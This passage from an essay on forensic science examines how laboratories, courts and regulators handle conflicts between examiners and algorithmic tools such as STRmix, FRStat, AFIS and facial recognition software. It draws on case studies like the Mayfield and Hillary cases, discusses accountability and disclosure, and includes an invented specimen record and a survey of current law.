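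Analysts also cannot question steps that a program hides from them. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues describe an audit of FST, an older program developed in New York City. The audit found that FST dropped some of the tested DNA locations from its calculation without telling the analyst. An analyst who relied on her sense that a result looked right would probably have missed this.

The researchers attribute the shifting descriptions to the prospect of cross-examination. Analysts stress their own expertise when a lawyer might call them mere operators, and the software when a lawyer might call them subjective. A simpler reading is that both descriptions are accurate, since analysts control what goes into the software but can't report anything until it produces a figure. Ten interviews in one laboratory are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also combined different people's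 statements into a collective account, so the study does not show how many analysts held both views. Nobody observed the analysts at work.

### Where lawyers, judges and managers divide

The rules for settling conflicts also have to satisfy people outside the laboratory. Swofford and Champod (2022) interviewed 15 people in American criminal justice between September and November 2021 for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*. They invited 22 people and stopped when they had three from each of five groups.

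| Group | View of categorical conclusions | Is source code needed to trust an algorithm? | Who should regulate algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | Appropriate and easy to understand | No, testing is enough | Forensic profession, with courts enforcing its guidelines |
| Laboratory managers | Acceptable if presented as an opinion | Two of the three said no | Forensic profession, with courts enforcing its guidelines |
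| Defence lawyers | Claim too much certainty | Yes | Independent body |
| Judges | Claim too much certainty | Yes | Independent body |
| Academics | Claim too much certainty | Useful, but there may be other ways to get the information | Independent body |

All five groups were open to algorithms in principle, and nearly everyone thought that courts could protect trade secrets while letting the defence inspect the code. But prosecutors feared that algorithms would make testimony harder to follow. The managers wanted software to supplement the examiner's judgement, not replace it, and one warned that laboratories might come to treat algorithms as infallible, as they had treated experts.

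That last preference is the most relevant to conflicts, but it does not resolve them, because a program that only supplements a judgement must still be given some weight when its output contradicts that judgement. The interviews covered nine topics, but not what a laboratory should do in that situation, so the study shows who would object to a procedure but not which procedure they would choose.

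Swofford and Champod also asked the interviewees about an earlier survey of fingerprint practitioners. About 80 per cent of those surveyed had worried that reporting probabilities would confuse lay people and help defence lawyers create reasonable doubt. The interviewees shared the worry about confusion but criticised the one about defence lawyers, because raising doubt is a defence lawyer's job. Examiners who bring that worry to an adjudication have a reason to resist any output that weakens an identification, even if the output is accurate.

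Each group in the table had three people, all chosen for their prominence in forensic policy, so the table cannot represent the views of American prosecutors or judges in general. The interviewer had also built one of the algorithms under discussion, which may have made some interviewees more polite about the algorithms.

### Brandon Mayfield

Case reports show how a mistake unfolded, but not how often such mistakes occur. The best-known mistake in fingerprint work followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police found a fingermark on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose AFIS searched tens of millions of people's prints and returned 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. An FBI examiner identified him as the source, and two colleagues agreed.

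In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI held to its conclusion, and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. An independent court-appointed expert also identified the print as Mayfield's on the same day that the Spanish police attributed it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was soon released.

The US Justice Department's Inspector General examined the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two men's prints were unusually alike, a known risk of searching a large database. After finding real similarities, the examiners reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print, seeing details in unclear parts of the mark because his print had them. They explained away a region that did not fit as the result of a separate touch.

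The software contributed to the error by finding a print that was very hard to tell from the right one. The rest of the error was human, including the verification, since the colleagues who checked the result already knew the first examiner's conclusion. Automation bias is a poor label for this, because the list ranked three other people above Mayfield and the examiner did not simply accept the top candidate.

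The AFIS output never conflicted with the FBI's conclusion. The only warning came from another laboratory, and the FBI argued against it. Referring the disagreement to a panel of examiners who had not taken sides would have been a better response in April, before anyone was arrested. The FBI's fingerprint units later adopted such a panel for internal disputes.

### Two programs in *People v. Hillary*

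Prosecutors charged Oral Hillary with the 2011 killing of twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Hillary was a former boyfriend of the boy's mother. The DNA evidence included a tiny trace from under the boy's fingernails. The makers of TrueAllele, the main rival to STRmix, analysed the data and found no statistical support for including Hillary. The prosecution later obtained a STRmix analysis that did support including him.

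In August 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result. The state police laboratory had produced the underlying data but had not validated STRmix for its own use. Validation mattered because STRmix relies on settings that describe how a particular laboratory's equipment behaves, and a laboratory normally derives them from its own validation tests. The judge acquitted Hillary the following month.

Neither the ruling nor the acquittal establishes which program was right about the fingernail trace. The two programs model DNA data differently, and with so little DNA, a modest difference in assumptions can change the answer.

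The case does show why a laboratory has to choose its program before it sees any results. Suppose two programs each wrongly support including an innocent person in 1 per cent of samples, and their errors are independent. Someone who runs both and reports whichever supports inclusion will be wrong in almost 2 per cent. The defence lawyer interviewed by Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues described a case in which prosecutors "shopped around" in this way. A laboratory that runs two programs should report both results, or decide beforehand how to combine them.

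### Arrests after facial recognition searches

Police analysts or detectives often review facial recognition searches, with less training than forensic examiners and no written procedure for resolving conflicts between their judgement and the algorithm's output. Three wrongful arrests show what information such reviewers had.

The first began with a theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. A state police analyst searched a still from the security video, and the software returned 243 photographs. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth, and that the analyst picked it as the best match. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she chose Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. When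 detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, although the analyst had chosen his photograph over eight that the software ranked higher.

In 2025, New York police searched for a delivery man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. Facial recognition software returned several candidates, including Trevis Williams, and the woman picked him from a set of photographs. The *New York Times* reported that August that she had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, while Williams was 6 feet 2 inches and about 70 pounds heavier. His phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

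In the third case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to take money from banks, and a facial recognition search led them to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. A detective, rather than an eyewitness, compared the bank footage with her licence and social media photographs and wrote that her features, build and hair matched. Officers arrested her in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time, as the Fargo news site InForum reported in March 2026.

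In the two cases with a line-up, the police treated the witness as a second source of evidence. The software had already selected people who looked like the offender, so a witness who went by looks was likely to repeat its mistake. This is the double counting described earlier, but it is easy to miss here because the witness never saw the software's list.

Height, weight, phone location and bank records cleared these people, and police could have obtained all of this information before the arrests. A forensic examiner should keep such facts out of a comparison, but a detective deciding whether to arrest someone has good reason to look for them. The reviewers seem to have looked no further once they saw a resemblance, even though a search of millions of faces will nearly always find someone who looks similar.

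### Mistakes that leave no trace

These cases became known because every person in them was innocent and could eventually prove it, or at least raise enough doubt to be released. Mayfield's arrest might have looked like a success for years if the Spanish police had not found Daoud.

When an examiner wrongly rejects a true match, no one is likely to challenge the error. She reports an "exclusion" or "inconclusive" result, investigators move on, and the offender has no reason to complain. The victim seldom learns that the software had pointed to the right candidate. The error is discovered only if someone repeats the comparison, perhaps because the offender is arrested for something else or a laboratory reopens old cases.

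Judging by known cases can be badly misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that examiners wrongly accept an algorithm's output in 10 cases and wrongly reject it in 100. If half of the wrong acceptances and 1 per cent of the wrong rejections come to light, the public will know of five cases of too much trust and one of too little. Anyone relying on those six cases would conclude that examiners trust software too readily, although wrong rejections were ten times as common. In reality, wrong acceptances could equally be the more common error, and we cannot tell from known cases which is.

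Laboratory rules can also hide wrong exclusions. The Army laboratory ran FRStat only when both examiners favoured a common source, so it could catch identifications with weak support but not exclusions that would have conflicted with the program's output. Swofford acknowledges that wrong exclusions matter but says FRStat was the wrong tool for finding them. The Escobar case may be an example of a wrong exclusion. If the 2011 identification was correct, the 2009 exclusion was a missed match, discovered only because the examiner happened to look again.

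### What laboratories have recorded

Laboratories' files could correct for this, since they include cases that newspapers never report. The Army laboratory's files should contain a usable record of one kind of conflict. Each file holds the examiner's opinion, the FRStat ratio and the reported conclusion, so someone could count how often two examiners favoured a common source without the program's support. Swofford does not publish this count. The laboratory could not post its protocols publicly online because of restrictions higher in the Army's chain of command, although it would disclose them in litigation.

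The FBI's count of its consensus panels covers disputes between people, not disputes between people and software. The laboratory in the Columbia study presumably keeps its STRmix outputs, but the researchers report no figures for reruns or rejected results.

The closest published data concern AFIS. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a study of one laboratory's searches over a year. The study counted how often examiners judged that a search had produced a preliminary association, meaning a candidate who might be the source. One examiner reached that judgement for 13.3 per cent of her AFIS results and another for 27.1 per cent. Searches of the county and federal systems were nearly five times as likely to produce an association as searches of the state system.

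CSAFE treats the gap between systems as a reason to study the software. The gap could also reflect whose prints each database contains, since people who commit crimes in a county may well be in that county's files. The gap between examiners is also hard to interpret unless they received comparable marks. Most importantly, the figures do not show who was right. An examiner who accepts twice as many candidates as her colleague may be finding matches that he misses or accepting false ones.

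To tell these apart, a laboratory would have to give the same searches to several examiners and include some marks whose source it knew. It would also have to recheck a random sample of the candidates its examiners rejected, including high-scoring ones, because any missed matches would be there. The Army laboratory already had its quality assurance lead re-examine randomly chosen cases each year. Extending that audit to exclusions, and running FRStat or a better program on each, would be a modest step. It would produce the first count of mistaken exclusions, which don't implicate an innocent person who could report the error.

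## Accountability and the law

When a reported identification turns out to be wrong, the laboratory's rule for conflicts largely determines who has to answer for it, because it determined who made the choice and what anyone wrote down about it. Suppose the laboratory in the window case reported that the suspect left the fingermark, although the algorithm's likelihood ratio (LR) was only 400, and later evidence shows that another man left it.

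### Who answers under each rule

If the laboratory left the decision to the examiner, she is accountable for the error, because she formed the opinion and chose to disregard the output. But unless the laboratory required her to record every run, the file may not show that the program's output failed to support her opinion. An investigator would see an ordinary mistake and have no reason to ask why she ignored a warning. The missing record can also hurt the examiner. If she had a good reason for rejecting the output, such as a smear that the program had treated as a ridge, she cannot prove that she thought of it at the time.

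A fixed procedure moves part of the responsibility to the people who wrote it. Suppose the procedure allows an identification at any LR of 100 or more, and the examiner and the adjudicator both followed it. The dispute is then about why the laboratory chose 100 and whether its tests supported that figure. The examiner can testify that she followed the procedure, but she may know nothing about how the laboratory set the threshold. The laboratory should therefore record who approved each version of the procedure and on what data, and be ready to send that person to court to defend it.

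If the laboratory reports the algorithm's output as the result, more parties share responsibility for it. The developer designed the program, the laboratory validated it, and an operator accepted the mark as suitable. The operator may be the only witness, and she can describe the image and settings she used but not explain why they produced an output of 400 instead of 40,000. Validation results can partly compensate for the missing explanation, since a court may trust a program that is nearly always right even if nobody can trace its steps. But those results describe the program's performance over many marks, while the defendant is disputing its output for a single mark.

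In the United States, the rule also affects whom the defence can cross-examine. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert could not support her opinion by telling the jury what an absent analyst had reported, if the report was testimonial, meaning roughly that the analyst made it for use as evidence. According to the federal judiciary's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), most lower courts that have considered the point think the decision also stops an expert from relying on such a report. A technical leader who chose the reported result without comparing the prints relies entirely on what the examiners saw, so the prosecution would probably have to call the examiners as well. It has no equivalent witness for the program's output, because nobody can cross-examine a program.

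### Blame without control

The person who signs a result may not have been able to prevent an error in it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who take the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

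Elish's main examples are accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor. They relied on a misleading reading because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, but early news reports blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. American reports concentrated on the pilots, although the manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish points out that, under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that can only be attributed to the pilot.

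A laboratory that reports the algorithm's output could put an examiner in the same position. She checks that the mark is suitable and that the program ran properly, then signs the report. If the LR is badly wrong for a mark that passed every check, the program has met its validation standard and the laboratory has followed its procedure, so the blame could fall on the examiner for missing an error she had no authority to dispute.

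Elish acknowledges that this does not always happen. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her article examines how people perceive blame, mainly in America, and leaves aside who is legally liable.

Forensic work gives further reasons for caution. The pilots had about four minutes, whereas an examiner can take days, consult a colleague or decline to sign. If she can override the output, it is fair to hold her responsible for how she uses that power. People can also shift blame to the machine, as happened after Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. A laboratory can reduce both problems by matching an examiner's responsibility to her authority. It should require her to give her reasons if she can override the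 output, and should not make her vouch for it if she cannot.

### Oversight that reassures too easily

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and he argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. One practical reason, which he gave in comments about bans on email accounts, is that the people who review the algorithm's decisions have many cases and little time (summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). He thinks that promising human oversight does harm because it makes a faulty or controversial tool look acceptable and helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

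Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed human supervision works. It could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic public review approved that justification.

Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments and the study of bail judges mostly support his view of what people can do. But the best of those judges and the workers at the child-maltreatment hotline show that some people can supervise an algorithm, especially if they have information it lacks.

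Public approval also cannot settle a particular conflict. A program that deserved approval can still mistake manufacturing scratches on a primer for marks made by a gun, and someone has to be able to stop that result. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with giving someone that power. Before telling a court that its examiners were a safeguard, a laboratory would have to test them and the program together on samples of known origin, then publish how often the examiners caught the program's errors and how often they overturned its correct results.

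### What the defence needs to know

A defendant cannot challenge a conflict he doesn't know about. Even the FBI's panel reports, which did mention a disagreement, left out each examiner's conclusion. The defendant's lawyer needs the examiner's first opinion and when she formed it, the program's name and version, and all its inputs and outputs. The lawyer also needs a statement of how the two results differed and a record of every later change of opinion, with the reason for it.

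Each of these records allows a different challenge. The time of the first opinion shows whether the examiner formed it before or after seeing the output. The software version matters because an update can change a likelihood ratio enormously, as happened with the DNA program that handled stutter in two ways. A defence expert can use the saved input to repeat the analysis or try other markings. The rejected runs show whether the laboratory got several results and reported the one it preferred.

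Defendants often ask for the program's source code as well. American courts have mostly refused, according to Swofford and Champod, accepting manufacturers' claims to trade secrecy and relying on validation studies instead. The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried thinks the courts were right to admit such evidence, but he argues that the defence must still have a fair chance to challenge its weight. Under his proposal, the defence would first have to show that the case involves a condition the validation studies did not adequately cover, and present expert testimony on why that condition could plausibly change the result. The manufacturer would then have to either let the defence test the program under that condition or hand over the code.

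His proposal suits conflicts well, because an examiner's reason for doubting an output is often a condition of this kind. If she records in the file that she thought the mark was more distorted than anything in the validation data, the defence already has much of what it needs for the first step. Otherwise, the defence has to discover the problem unaided.

Source code is less useful when a program has learned from examples. The scholar Nutter points out that even the manufacturer can hardly interpret the code of a machine-learning system. The defence would learn more from testing such a program than from reading its code.

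American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it is material, a duty the Supreme Court established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). An algorithm's failure to support an identification may well qualify, but prosecutors can disclose the output only if someone saved it.

### A specimen record

This invented record shows how the laboratory in the window case might disclose the conflict. The laboratory's procedure requires examiners to form an opinion and then run the program.

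| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Items | Fingermark W1 from the window; right index print of Mr A |
| First opinion | 3 March, 10:15. Examiner 1: identification. She relied on 11 ridge features and a crease |
| Verification | 3 March, 14:40. Examiner 2, who did not know Examiner 1's conclusion: identification, for the same reasons |
| Program | Version 3.2. The procedure requires an LR of at least 10,000 for an identification. The technical leader approved this threshold in January |
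| Input | Image W1-b and the 11 features, which Examiner 1 marked before she saw any output. The program does not measure creases |
| Output | 4 March, 09:05. LR of 400. Nobody ran the program on this mark at any other time |
| Conflict | Both examiners favoured identification, but the LR was below the threshold |
| Checks | Image and settings correct. In tests on marks of similar quality, 40% of same-finger pairs had an LR below 10,000, and 3 of 2,000 different-finger pairs had an LR of 400 or more |
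| Changes of mind | Examiner 1: none. Examiner 2, 5 March, after seeing the output: withdrew the identification but still favours Mr A as the source. On a second look, she thought the crease might be a smear on the glass |
| Decision | 6 March. Technical leader, who had not compared the prints and knew nothing else about the case: report an LR of 400 in favour of Mr A as the source, and no identification. Reason: the identification depended on the crease, and the examiners disagree about it |
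| Disclosure | This record, the image, the markings, the output file and the procedure go to both sides with the report |

The times show that both examiners committed to a conclusion before they saw the LR, and the output entry shows that the laboratory did not keep running the program until it got a favourable result. A defence lawyer could ask Examiner 1 why she still trusts the crease. The prosecution could point out that an LR below the threshold is common for true matches of this quality. Nobody can tell from the record whether Examiner 2 corrected a mistake or deferred to the program, but a court can see that she changed her mind after seeing the output and can assess her reason.

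### The law in November 2026

Laws and standards cover parts of this, but none of the four below sets out a full procedure for conflicts.

| Rule | Status | What it provides for a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 | A power to override, and a two-person check for some biometric searches |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Not adopted, and its future is doubtful | Nothing direct |
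| UK Forensic Science Regulator's code | In force in England and Wales | General quality requirements, but no rule for choosing between examiner and program |
| ISO 21043-4 | Published in 2025; voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body requires it | A common form for opinions, but no rule for choosing |

In the EU AI Act, Article 14 comes closest to addressing conflicts between examiners and algorithms. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any given case to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. The Article 14 duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

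Article 14 does not specify when an override is right, who decides when two overseers disagree, or whether a defendant must be told about an override. It also has the weakness Green criticises, since giving people the power to override does not make them good at using it.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a street camera. Nobody may act on the system's identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a disagreement from either one blocks action. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The rule also doesn't protect victims when reviewers wrongly reject a true match.

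Some important forensic software may fall outside the Act. In their 2025 commentary *Scientific imperialism*, Biedermann and Kotsoglou write that probabilistic genotyping is not artificial intelligence. If regulators agree, Article 14 will not apply when a DNA analyst disagrees with STRmix's output.

In American federal courts, Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts of the case. This covers an examiner who relies on a program, but not output that reaches the court without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin imagines a police officer testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Furman gives the more realistic example of a witness who pressed the button on a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works.

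Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to algorithmic output. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The wording in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought this scope too broad. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

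In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would also require notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert who could explain how the system reliably produced the result. The committee then held the draft back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting in October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the results of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

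Rule 707 would seldom govern a conflict even if the judiciary adopted it, because forensic examiners normally testify as experts under Rule 702. Rule 702 does give the defence an argument, because an examiner who disregarded her own laboratory's validated program would have to explain why doing so was a reliable way to apply her method.

The draft note to Rule 707 has no legal force, but it contains some useful ideas. Judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. An opponent might also discredit the output by showing earlier inconsistencies, such as a previous run with a different LR, or a specific contradiction, which could include an examiner's contrary opinion.

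The Forensic Science Regulator's code has had statutory force in England and Wales since October 2023. Breaching it is not in itself an offence, but a court may take a breach into account. Its requirements on validation, records and cognitive bias apply to both the examiner's work and the program, but they do not determine which result to report. Under the Criminal Procedure Rules, an expert must summarise in her report any range of opinion on a question and give reasons for her own view. She must also tell the court and the parties if she later departs from a report already served as evidence. This duty to disclose a change of view would not apply to Examiner 2 in the specimen record, because she changed her mind before the laboratory issued its report. It is unclear whether a program's output counts as part of a range of opinion.

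In *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann explain that ISO 21043-4 applies to every forensic discipline and covers both human judgement and statistical models. Under the standard, examiners are to assess a likelihood ratio, so an examiner and a program that both followed it would at least state their results in the same form. But none of the clauses they discuss covers an examiner whose ratio differs from the program's. The standard also permits categorical opinions, as long as examiners do not present them as facts.

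### The German dispute over thresholds

In 2023, the German forensic scientists Hahn and colleagues recommended thresholds for reporting LRs from probabilistic genotyping. If the LR was 30 billion or more, an expert could state that, from her point of view, there was "no reasonable doubt" that the DNA came from a particular person. Laboratories would discard some lower results, including LRs of up to 1 million. This fixed procedure departs from the software's output in both directions, by turning some LRs into categorical conclusions and ignoring others.

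Berger and colleagues objected in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2024, and Hahn and colleagues replied. As Biedermann and Kotsoglou describe the exchange, Berger and colleagues argued that the thresholds misrepresent what an LR means, and that a conclusion about the source of the DNA is outside the expert's field and is for the court to draw. Hahn and colleagues answered that German courts expect more than a number. They wrote that a court given an LR always asks for the expert's opinion on what it means, and remains free to reject that opinion.

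Discarding an LR of 1 million is hard to defend if the program is well calibrated, because no more than one non-contributor in a million would get an LR that high. If validation showed that the program overstated such results, the laboratory could correct them instead of discarding them.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou see the exchange as a sign that parts of forensic science are confused about the expert's role, but they aim their criticism at Hahn and colleagues and praise the objections of Berger and colleagues. They argue that a judge's question cannot authorise an expert to go beyond her expertise. German law makes the court responsible for weighing the evidence and treats the expert's testimony as part of that evidence. They also draw on decision theory, according to which it makes sense to attribute the DNA to someone only if:

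LR × prior odds > cost of a wrong attribution / cost of a missed attribution

The expert can supply the likelihood ratio. The prior odds depend on the other evidence in the case, and the seriousness of each possible error depends on values that the law has to settle.

A fixed LR threshold ignores the other evidence in a case. If nothing but the DNA distinguished the suspect from 8 billion other people, an LR of 30 billion would give odds of about 4 to 1 that the DNA was his. If other evidence had already put those odds at 1 to 10, an LR of 1 million would raise them to 100,000 to 1. Yet the expert could declare the first result free of reasonable doubt, and the laboratory might discard the second.

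Hahn and colleagues are right that an LR on its own can confuse a court. Biedermann and Kotsoglou would have the expert explain only what an LR is and relate it to the two propositions, which may not help a confused judge much. The expert could say more without using a threshold, for example by showing how the same LR changes several different starting odds.

In practice, the court may also have little freedom to disagree. Biedermann and Kotsoglou argue that once an expert has named the source of the DNA, anyone else will find it harder to justify another view. This would include a second analyst who thought the mixture had more contributors and calculated an LR below 30 billion. The court would hear of her doubts only if the laboratory had recorded them and passed them on.
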